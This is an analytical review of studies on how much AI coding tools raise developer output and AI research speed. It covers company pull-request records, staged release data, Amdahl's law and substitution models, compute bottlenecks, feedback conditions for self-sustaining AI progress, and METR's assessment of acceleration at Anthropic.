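In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He et al. obtained the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

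Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output by slightly more, so new staff don't explain the rise. But a before-and-after comparison of the whole company also includes the effects of everything else that changed that year.

Comparing AI users with non-users would have been worse, because the early adopters had opened far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using the tools. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between people and of any pressure that the target put on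 everyone. It fails if keen developers also changed their habits in the month they adopted AI, for example by working longer hours. Adopters' output was flat beforehand, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a change that began at the same time.

The main estimate from this method is a gain of 1.46x at the level of AI use in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter versions, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, and the second is not statistically significant. Both may be too low because they count the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as an effect of time, although AI may have caused much of it. The raw 2.09x figure may be too high because it counts the whole rise as an effect of AI. A real gain is likely, but it could be anywhere from modest to nearly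 double.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the target doesn't seem to have led staff to split their work into smaller ones. Staff also didn't mainly add routine maintenance. At April 2026 usage, the number of pull requests for new features had grown 2.1x and the number for bug fixes 2.6x, compared with 1.8x for all kinds. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data from the company, so they could not tell whether the added fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

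The company was an unusually good place for AI to succeed. It set no limit on spending, and its monthly Claude Code bill per developer rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. It also had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding on mature projects. Senior engineers gained about as much as junior ones, unlike in the Copilot experiments by Cui's group.

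### Who reviewed the extra code

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1x while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5x, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company handled the increase mostly by having AI tools do the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
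| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together with the growth in volume, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests received no human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. The number of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer rose by about two-thirds, far less than the total number of pull requests did.

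Review slowed the work down. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. If the company had kept its old review standard, its output would probably have risen much less.

It is hard to say how much harm the lower standard did. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, but it drifted down from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but none of these figures would detect code that works today and is hard to change next year.

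### From lines of code to releases

A merged pull request is only part of a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at six stages, from lines of code to releases (packaged versions that other people can install). It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone and return a pull request.

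They paired each adopter with a developer who had not adopted the tool and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Using the previous year avoids a comparison group full of people who use AI privately. They measured each developer's change from the preceding 11 weeks and treated the difference between the two changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption as the lasting effect.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
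|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

The widely quoted gains of 180% in coding activity, measured in commits, and 30% in releases are sums of separate estimates for autocomplete and agents. No single group of developers achieved either gain. The autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025. There is no release estimate for autonomous agents, because they can't publish releases themselves.

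These are averages of percentage changes, which give occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 13%. Among the most active quarter of developers, supervised agents raised commits by 62%, compared with the average of 109%.

Some of the fall from 109% to 20% could come from measuring different people at different stages. A percentage change needs a starting figure above zero, so the estimate for releases covers only people who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. They are a minority of the sample and probably more active than the rest. However, Demirer and colleagues report the same decline among developers at every level of activity, so this difference is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

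Selection bias is harder to correct. A developer may start using Claude Code because a busy project is about to begin, and the pairing only partly accounts for this. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that adopters made 23% more commits. Even if that whole increase is bias, it is far below the 109% increase for supervised agents.

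Other evidence suggests that the estimates are still too high. The open-source projects in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) were already becoming more active before they adopted AI, and their activity showed no reliable jump afterwards. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that generative AI, at the rate US developers were using it at the end of 2024, increased commits by only 2.4%. It also cites studies of Copilot's gradual rollout, in which access raised commits by 5.5% and merged pull requests by 6%. Demirer and colleagues consider their autocomplete result consistent with the 26% gain in Cui's experiments, but that gain was in pull requests, which rose by 11% in Demirer's study.

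The decline from stage to stage is probably more reliable than any single percentage, because a keen developer's extra energy should raise releases as well as commits. To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues built a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as checking code or deciding what to ship. They fitted the model to the autocomplete figures and found that extra code is a poor substitute for missing human work.

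With the paper's fitted values, even unlimited code that took no effort to write would raise releases by only about 9% if people put no more effort into the later stages. Autocomplete had already raised them by about that much. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so in this model they must also have helped with later stages. The model has two free parameters fitted to five figures and treats every stage alike, so it is better as an illustration than as a measurement. It does suggest that tools that help with reviewing and releasing software would now increase finished output more than tools that write code even faster.

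### New apps and shipped features

To see whether people wanted the additional software, Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores and added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Total use of new releases did not rise in either store, nor in Google's app store, where the number of new apps had recovered only modestly from a long decline. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

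Developers might be publishing apps that weren't worth building without AI, much as METR's respondents took on low-value tasks because AI made them quick. But total use might also have stayed flat even if the new apps were good, because people have limited time to discover and use them. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which includes nearly everything an AI laboratory writes for its research.

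Company records cover some of that internal work. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, gave data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies to Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two doctoral students in economics at Harvard. According to Jellyfish's summary of a preliminary version of their paper, engineers coded faster with AI and quality did not seem to suffer, but the companies did not ship significantly more features. Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* describes a dispute over whether AI frees engineers for more creative work or leads firms to demand more code. The preliminary paper found no shift toward higher-value work.

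If the keenest and best-run companies adopted AI first, that should have made the tools look more useful, so the lack of a clear rise in features is notable. But the summary doesn't give the size of the estimate or its margin of error, and a moderate gain could be statistically insignificant. The summary suggests that the saved time might have gone to several things, including extra testing and fixing old bugs, and some of that work is useful even though it doesn't add features.

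### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Those studies measure what happens when developers start using AI. Forecasters also need to know what happens when people who already use it get a better model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later a US export control directive forced it to withdraw the model from all customers until 1 July. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69% on the software-task benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80% for Fable 5.

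Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treats the suspension as a natural experiment, in which an outside event replaces METR's coin flip. The 297 developers in the affected group were keen, since they had all opened a pull request with Fable 5 in its first three days. But they did not choose when to lose the model, and Hua compares them with themselves. The estimate is the difference in their merge rate (the share of pull requests merged within seven days) between the periods with and without Fable 5. It is adjusted for changes in the merge rate of a comparison group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and, as far as the records show, never Fable 5.

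Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The causal identification is good, but merge rate is a poor measure of productivity. A developer who opens ten pull requests and merges nine has a merge rate of 90%. If a better model lets the same developer open twenty and merge eighteen, output doubles but the merge rate is still 90%.

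The rate also had little room to rise, because developers already merged more than 90% of their pull requests. In a sample of 2,019, the pull requests' own authors had merged 95%, usually within half an hour, so a merge mainly shows that the author was satisfied. The developers also had little exposure to Fable 5. They had used it for only three days before the suspension, and afterwards only 27% of their Claude-labelled pull requests named it. Adjusting for this partial use, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points for pull requests that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

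Counts of pull requests would be more informative. The affected developers opened 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it, so they did not visibly slow down when they lost the model. But these counts have no sound baseline, because the comparison group's numbers fell sharply, partly due to how Hua had sampled it.

Hua gets a better count from six ordinary model upgrades between February and September 2026. Developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more pull requests in the following week than those who stayed with another model, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Developers chose whether to switch, and the keener ones probably switched first. That would tend to exaggerate the gain, so a large immediate jump is unlikely.

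The title of Hua's paper is too strong, because small gains at each upgrade can add up. Anthropic upgraded Opus five times in those eight months. Five gains of 2.4% would compound to 13%, and five gains at the top of the interval would compound to 63%. A week is also too short for people to discover what a new model can do.

Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect on commits among early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and they attribute this mainly to the model. Both results could be right, since Hua's upgrades start from Opus 4.5, which may have been an unusually useful step. But it is risky to credit a model with a gain because the gain followed its release. He and colleagues tested a date in August 2025, a month in which none of the three models in their analysis came out, and found as large an effect as for the real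 release dates. Anthropic did release Opus 4.1 that month, so this was not a clean test, but output and AI use were both rising so steadily that almost any date might have looked important.

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. Pull request descriptions did not get longer or mention more files after the upgrades, which suggests that developers had not moved on to harder tasks. If so, a stronger model will raise output only once developers trust it with work they now do themselves, and gains in output will lag behind gains in benchmark scores.

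### Whether review would hold back an AI laboratory

None of these researchers studied an AI laboratory, where much of the code has a different purpose. A researcher may write a script to test one idea, run it once and never open it again. No maintainer has to accept it, and it needs no customers. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, writing such a script could be fully automated, meaning that AI writes the code and no person has to review it. The company He and colleagues studied also gained most in its newer repositories, which resemble experimental code more than an old product does.

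That means the 30% rise in releases understates how much more experimental code a laboratory could write, but researchers might not learn proportionally more from it. A bug in a product may crash the program or annoy a customer, but a bug in an experiment can produce a believable wrong result. GPT-6 Astra reported such a result in Epoch's tests, and somebody had to understand the experiment to notice the error, so skipping code review would only have moved the checking to the results. Some of that checking is easy, such as repeating a run or comparing it with a known baseline, but deciding whether an unexpected result is real can take longer than reading the script.

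Laboratories also maintain large shared systems for training models and serving them to users. A bad change to these systems can waste an expensive training run or interrupt everyone's work, so human review is likely to slow this code about as much as it does at other software companies. Managers could relax the review rules, as the company with the doubling target did, and would have more reason to if automated reviewers proved reliable. Review therefore slows a laboratory more when its engineers spend more of their time on shared systems rather than disposable experiments, and when its managers tolerate fewer mistakes.

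## How faster coding translates into faster research

Suppose that coding takes up a share p of the time a research project needs, and that AI makes coding s times as fast without changing anything else. The coding then takes p ÷ s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer, and the same calculation applies to research. If coding is half of the work, the 0.84x coding speed from METR's 2025 trial gives an overall research speed of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 0.84), or 0.91x. Doubling coding speed gives 1.33x. Even instant coding gives only 2x, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

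Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as the company's staff produced more code with AI, human review became a new bottleneck, much as it did at ordinary software companies.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula makes three assumptions that are not quite true of an AI laboratory: that research always needs coding and other work in the same proportions, that the two never overlap, and that researchers attempt the same projects as before.

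Researchers often write the code for one experiment while another is running. If a run takes eight hours and the code for the next one takes five, halving the coding time doesn't bring the next result any sooner. Amdahl's law would overstate the speedup here because it adds the two times together, giving a drop from 13 hours to 10.5.

It can also be too pessimistic, because researchers take on new work when coding takes less time. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Presumably nobody would have spent that long, so the fixes saved no time on existing work, but they still had some value.

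Proportions can change too. A researcher who can get code almost for free might test three versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1 they are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other, and above 1 they are substitutes. Kwa uses a standard formula for the gain when researchers divide their time as well as possible:

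research speedup = (p·s^(σ − 1) + 1 − p)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

The formula becomes Amdahl's law when σ = 0 and reduces to s^p when σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. The table uses p = 0.5.

| σ | Coding at 0.84x | Coding at 2x | Coding at 10x | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 0.91x | 1.33x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 0.91x | 1.37x | 2.3x | 4x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.92x | 1.41x | 3.2x | no limit |
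| 2 | 0.92x | 1.50x | 5.5x | no limit |

Which row is right makes little difference for effects as small as those in METR's trials, but a great deal if coding becomes ten times as fast. We can't determine which row applies from any trial of coding speed.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

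If coding takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law implies that even instant code would let them finish at most twice as many projects, so they would need only twice as much code. Kwa concludes from the eightfold increase that code can partly replace other kinds of work. He assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and would not write eight times as much code unless the extra was worth having.

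In the Cobb-Douglas version of his estimate, the gain per researcher is 8^0.5, or 2.83x, if non-coding work gets no faster. He then tries other values of σ and works out what each implies about coding speed.

| σ | Implied coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

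The gain in research speed depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, coding must have become far faster to explain the extra output, which leaves researchers much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, a smaller increase in coding speed can explain the same output, because researchers also spend more of their time coding. The offset is nearly exact only because the reported multiple happens to be close to e², or 7.4.

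The estimate is much more sensitive to p, the share of researchers' time that coding took up before AI. Kwa sets p at 50% because most people he asks find that reasonable. In the Cobb-Douglas version, the gain falls below 2x if p is less than a third.

A bigger question is how much of the new code is equivalent to the old. Kwa adjusts for this by assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.33x and 2.66x. He also considers that code written with AI may be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code and a gain of 1.84x to 2.08x.

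Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, thought that more than one discount might apply. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, researchers are producing roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and the Cobb-Douglas gain is only about 1.6x. Other readers pointed out that much of the code merged at Anthropic is for products such as Claude Code, which bring in revenue but don't necessarily advance research. One developer found that agents let his team test product ideas faster, but the team didn't come up with good ideas more often.

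On wordiness, Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to eight times. AI already wrote most of the code when that rise began, and he has heard that the newer models are not much wordier. His reply is reasonable, though he concedes that people may tolerate more bloated code once they stop reading it. It is a weaker response to the concern about low-value work, which becomes more tempting as code gets easier to produce.

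Kwa infers from the eightfold rise that code must be a fairly good substitute for other work. A critic who finds that implausible can infer instead that researchers write more code than is useful, perhaps because it is fun or because colleagues notice it. METR's 2025 trial somewhat supports this view, since developers kept choosing tools that slowed them down. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x is possible, and it could be too low if AI also helps with work other than coding. But two moderate discounts would bring it well below 2x, so the code figures alone do not establish that researchers' output has doubled.

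### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and making them faster does not give them more of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough formula for the effect on AI R&D, meaning the search for better algorithms and training methods:

R&D speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

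Labour speed means how much faster everyone would have to do all their work, including meetings, to achieve without AI what they now achieve with it. Making everyone four times as fast is much more useful than hiring four times as many people, so surveys that don't distinguish the two are hard to interpret.

With the same computing power, a labour speed of 4x raises R&D speed to about 2.15x. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. Overall progress therefore speeds up by about 1.75x. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour, which would put the overall speedup between about 1.3x and 2.1x.

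The same steps apply to coding trials. If coding is half of the work, Amdahl's law gives the labour speed, and the other two steps follow from that speed.

| Coding speed | Labour speed | R&D speed | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84x | 0.91x | 0.95x | 0.97x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.17x | 1.11x |

If the 2025 result had held for all the coding at a laboratory, it would have slowed AI progress by only about 3%, while a doubling of coding speed would have sped it up by only 11%. An error in the measured effect on coding therefore causes a much smaller error in the estimated pace of AI progress.

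### Whether computing power caps the gain

In Redwood Research's formula, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power, so there is no upper limit. Many people doubt this. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware.

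The argument for a cap on research speed is that researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. As the best models grow, a convincing test takes more computing power. A laboratory with a thousand times as many good ideas and the same chips would then mostly have more ideas waiting to be tested.

The counterargument is that researchers can replace some experiments with better thinking. They can drop weak ideas before testing them, design experiments that answer several questions at once, or predict a large model's behaviour from smaller models. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments.

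Even if labour and computing power are complements, the resulting cap on R&D speed may be too high to matter soon. If the two have equal weight and computing power is fixed, unlimited labour could speed up R&D by at most 2x when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, 16x when it is 0.8, and 512x when it is 0.9. Showing that σ is below 1 proves that a limit exists, but the two sides mostly disagree about how high it is.

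Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily substitute computing power for employees should buy more of it per employee. The size of this response gives an estimate of σ.

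Their first version uses the quantity of computing power and finds σ = 2.58, so computing power and labour are good substitutes. Their second version counts how many experiments the company could run at the scale of its largest models, and finds σ close to zero, meaning that extra labour is almost useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computation became much cheaper over the decade, while models grew so fast that an experiment at full scale became more expensive relative to wages. In the second version, more efficient software can do little to ease the bottleneck, because the same improvements raise the effective size of the models that experiments have to match.

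The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to assume that research used a third as much computing power as training at every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing power for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs. The estimate of σ would not be biased if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, but it would be if the true ratio changed over the decade.

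Laboratories could produce better evidence by randomly giving some teams more computing power, one of the experiments proposed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Automation beyond coding

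The 2x limit from Amdahl's law applies only while half of the work gets no faster. If AI also learns to plan experiments and interpret results, p rises and the limit rises with it. When σ is below 1, the most that researchers can gain from unlimited AI labour on a share p of their tasks is

(1 − p)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this ceiling with σ = 0.61. Automating half of research tasks could multiply research output by up to 5.9, and automating 90% could multiply it by up to about 370. Output reaches these limits only if people move to the tasks that AI cannot do and there is enough AI labour for all the others.

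In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining explosion requires AI to take over more kinds of task, so that the remaining human work doesn't limit progress, and to do more research per unit of computing power, so that a fixed stock of chips can cover the growing number of tasks. Each of these gains must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that the first condition probably holds and that the second is close to the borderline. When he varied his inputs within their margins of error, an explosion followed in 49% of simulations.

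The 49% figure is not the probability that it will happen. The model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computing power they need for experiments, so it assumes away the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

### When feedback sustains itself

Better AI models can speed up research, which in turn can produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues call this feedback a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps getting faster with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. AI can speed up research considerably without meeting this condition.

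Their test multiplies three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

Each round of improvement leads to a larger one if the product is above 1 and a smaller one if it is below 1, in which case the extra speed fades.

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they estimate that a 15% improvement in efficiency adds about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by at least 15%, because that effort eventually improves algorithms enough to gain another point.

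The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that many developers used in METR's 2025 trial. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Taking that report at face value and assuming that 3.7 Sonnet gave no gain, they get a 9% increase in productivity per point. Starting from the trial's 0.84x instead would raise this to only 10%, so whether early-2025 tools helped or hurt barely affects the result.

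Other inputs matter more. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, rather than threefold. Using that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their 9%. But the 9% treats a gain in labour as a gain in total research effort. Allowing for fixed computing power with Redwood Research's exponent would cut it to about 5%. Tadepalli likewise finds that efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty in his result.

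The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calculation is better evidence that feedback was not yet self-sustaining than that it won't become so.

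Even a real acceleration might be brief. Suppose AI is especially good at tuning kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If those programs already run at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double their speed, and further progress has to come from something else. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to reports that agents contribute to frontier research but take only the low-hanging fruit, and compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If agents quickly made the easy improvements, that pace would be a poor guide to later progress.

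Computing power will grow too, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This could keep progress accelerating even if the feedback loop through better algorithms is too weak to do so alone.

### Assisted and delegated work

The coding speed in all these calculations depends on how people work with AI. Developers in the 2025 trial lost time to prompting, waiting and checking, but engineers would lose less time this way if they could hand over a whole task and trust the result.

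In a hypothetical example, a task takes an engineer 60 minutes by hand. Instructing an agent takes 5 minutes, the agent runs for 30, and checking its work takes 15. If the work fails the check, the engineer redoes the task by hand.

| How the engineer works | Failure rate | Engineer's average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the agent, checks everything | 20% | 62 minutes | 0.97x |
| Does other work meanwhile, checks everything | 20% | 32 minutes | 1.9x |
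| The same, with a better agent | 5% | 23 minutes | 2.6x |
| Checks nothing; each error later costs 2 hours | 5% | 11 minutes | 5.5x |
| Checks nothing; each error later costs 8 hours | 5% | 29 minutes | 2.1x |

The first two rows describe the same agent doing the same task. In a trial, people who sat and watched it work would be slightly slower than without it, while an engineer who had other useful work to do would get almost twice as much done. Delegation can therefore bring a large gain even when a trial measures a slowdown in assisted work. But delegation alone would probably not have reversed METR's result, because the developers spent little time waiting and the output of early-2025 models needed so much checking and correction.

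In the last two rows, whether skipping the checks saves time overall depends on how much time a mistake wastes. With a 5% failure rate, checking everything is worthwhile if an undetected error wastes more than six hours. As agents become more reliable, people can stop checking more of their work, and the gain can rise quickly even if the agents run no faster.

Anthropic has some evidence that its agents are becoming more reliable. For a year, its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it mid-task less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The size of the rise is uncertain because another copy of Claude judged these sessions and staff may have changed which tasks they gave it. An uncorrected session may also contain a mistake that nobody noticed.

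Automated review can replace some of the human checking. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai and found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review. But it would have missed the rest, so it is not yet reliable enough to be the only check on code where a mistake could waste days of work.

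## Measurements of AI research itself

Estimating a research speedup with Amdahl's law requires a measured coding speedup, and until mid-2026 most of the measurements came from ordinary software development. In the second half of 2026, METR ran an experiment on a research task and examined Anthropic's internal records, and OpenAI published figures about its own researchers.

### Two models on the same task

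In METR's fixed-task pilot of 30 November 2026, participants tried to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new examples. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8x.

This is the only late-2026 measurement that used random assignment, but nobody worked without AI, so its 1.8x speedup for Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 can't be compared directly with the 0.84x from 2025. Compared with working without AI, the speedup from Fable 5 would be 1.8x if Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, 3.6x if Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed, and 1.5x if it slowed them to 0.84x.

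A large time saving can also lead to only a small difference in the final result. Suppose that people with Opus 4.6 make the script three times as fast in eight hours. People with Fable 5 reach the same speed in 4.4 hours, but by then they have found nearly all the easy improvements, so they finish the day with a script 3.2 times as fast as the original. A laboratory gets the full benefit of engineers working 1.8 times as fast only if they have another script to move on to.

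The result looks very different from Hua's 2.4% gain in the week after a model upgrade. This may be because Hua's developers chose their own work, while METR's participants all had to push one hard task as far as they could. The task also suited AI unusually well, because an agent can change the script, time it, and keep the change if it helps, whereas much research can't be scored so quickly and reliably.

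### Research questions with no answer to look up

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on something closer to a whole project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome, so the failure was probably not specific to Claude.

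Two case studies are too few to give a success rate, and authors who have already answered a question may judge different answers too harshly. Both models are also older than the ones the laboratories were using by November. Still, on these two projects the agents could do the coding without help but their research was not good enough, which fits the AI Futures Project's forecast, where coding comes first and research taste later.

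### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's records to find out whether its research was getting faster and whether AI was the reason. They published their conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

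Anthropic gave METR extensive internal information, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, and staff surveys, according to the list that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore drew its own conclusions from data supplied by Anthropic, including test scores it had to take on trust.

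METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

### A jump or a lasting change

The unreleased models are important to this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate.

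In the spring, Anthropic put its older trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend, a lead of about five months. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score is limited evidence of the best Anthropic could do, but it isn't evidence of a faster trend either.

A single jump is hard to tell from a lasting change in pace at first, but the difference becomes clearer over time. If Anthropic had gained 5.8 points once and otherwise kept to 13.6 a year, its total gain would have been 43% above normal over one year but only 21% above normal over two. A jump of that size alone can't explain an estimate of 1.9x after a full year, and Brinsa reports that METR found a lasting change more plausible in light of the newer unreleased models.

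### What the confidence interval leaves out

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions that turn benchmark results into points on a scale. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa adds that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

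An invented example shows how such an assumption can create or remove an acceleration. Three models come out a year apart and solve 50%, 70% and 90% of a benchmark's tasks. Each model solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, and that difficulty is the model's ability.

| Tasks solved | Ability if difficulties are spread evenly | Ability if difficulties follow a bell curve |
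|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 70% | 70 | 0.524 |
| 90% | 90 | 1.282 |
| Second year's gain ÷ first year's gain | 1.0 | 1.4 |

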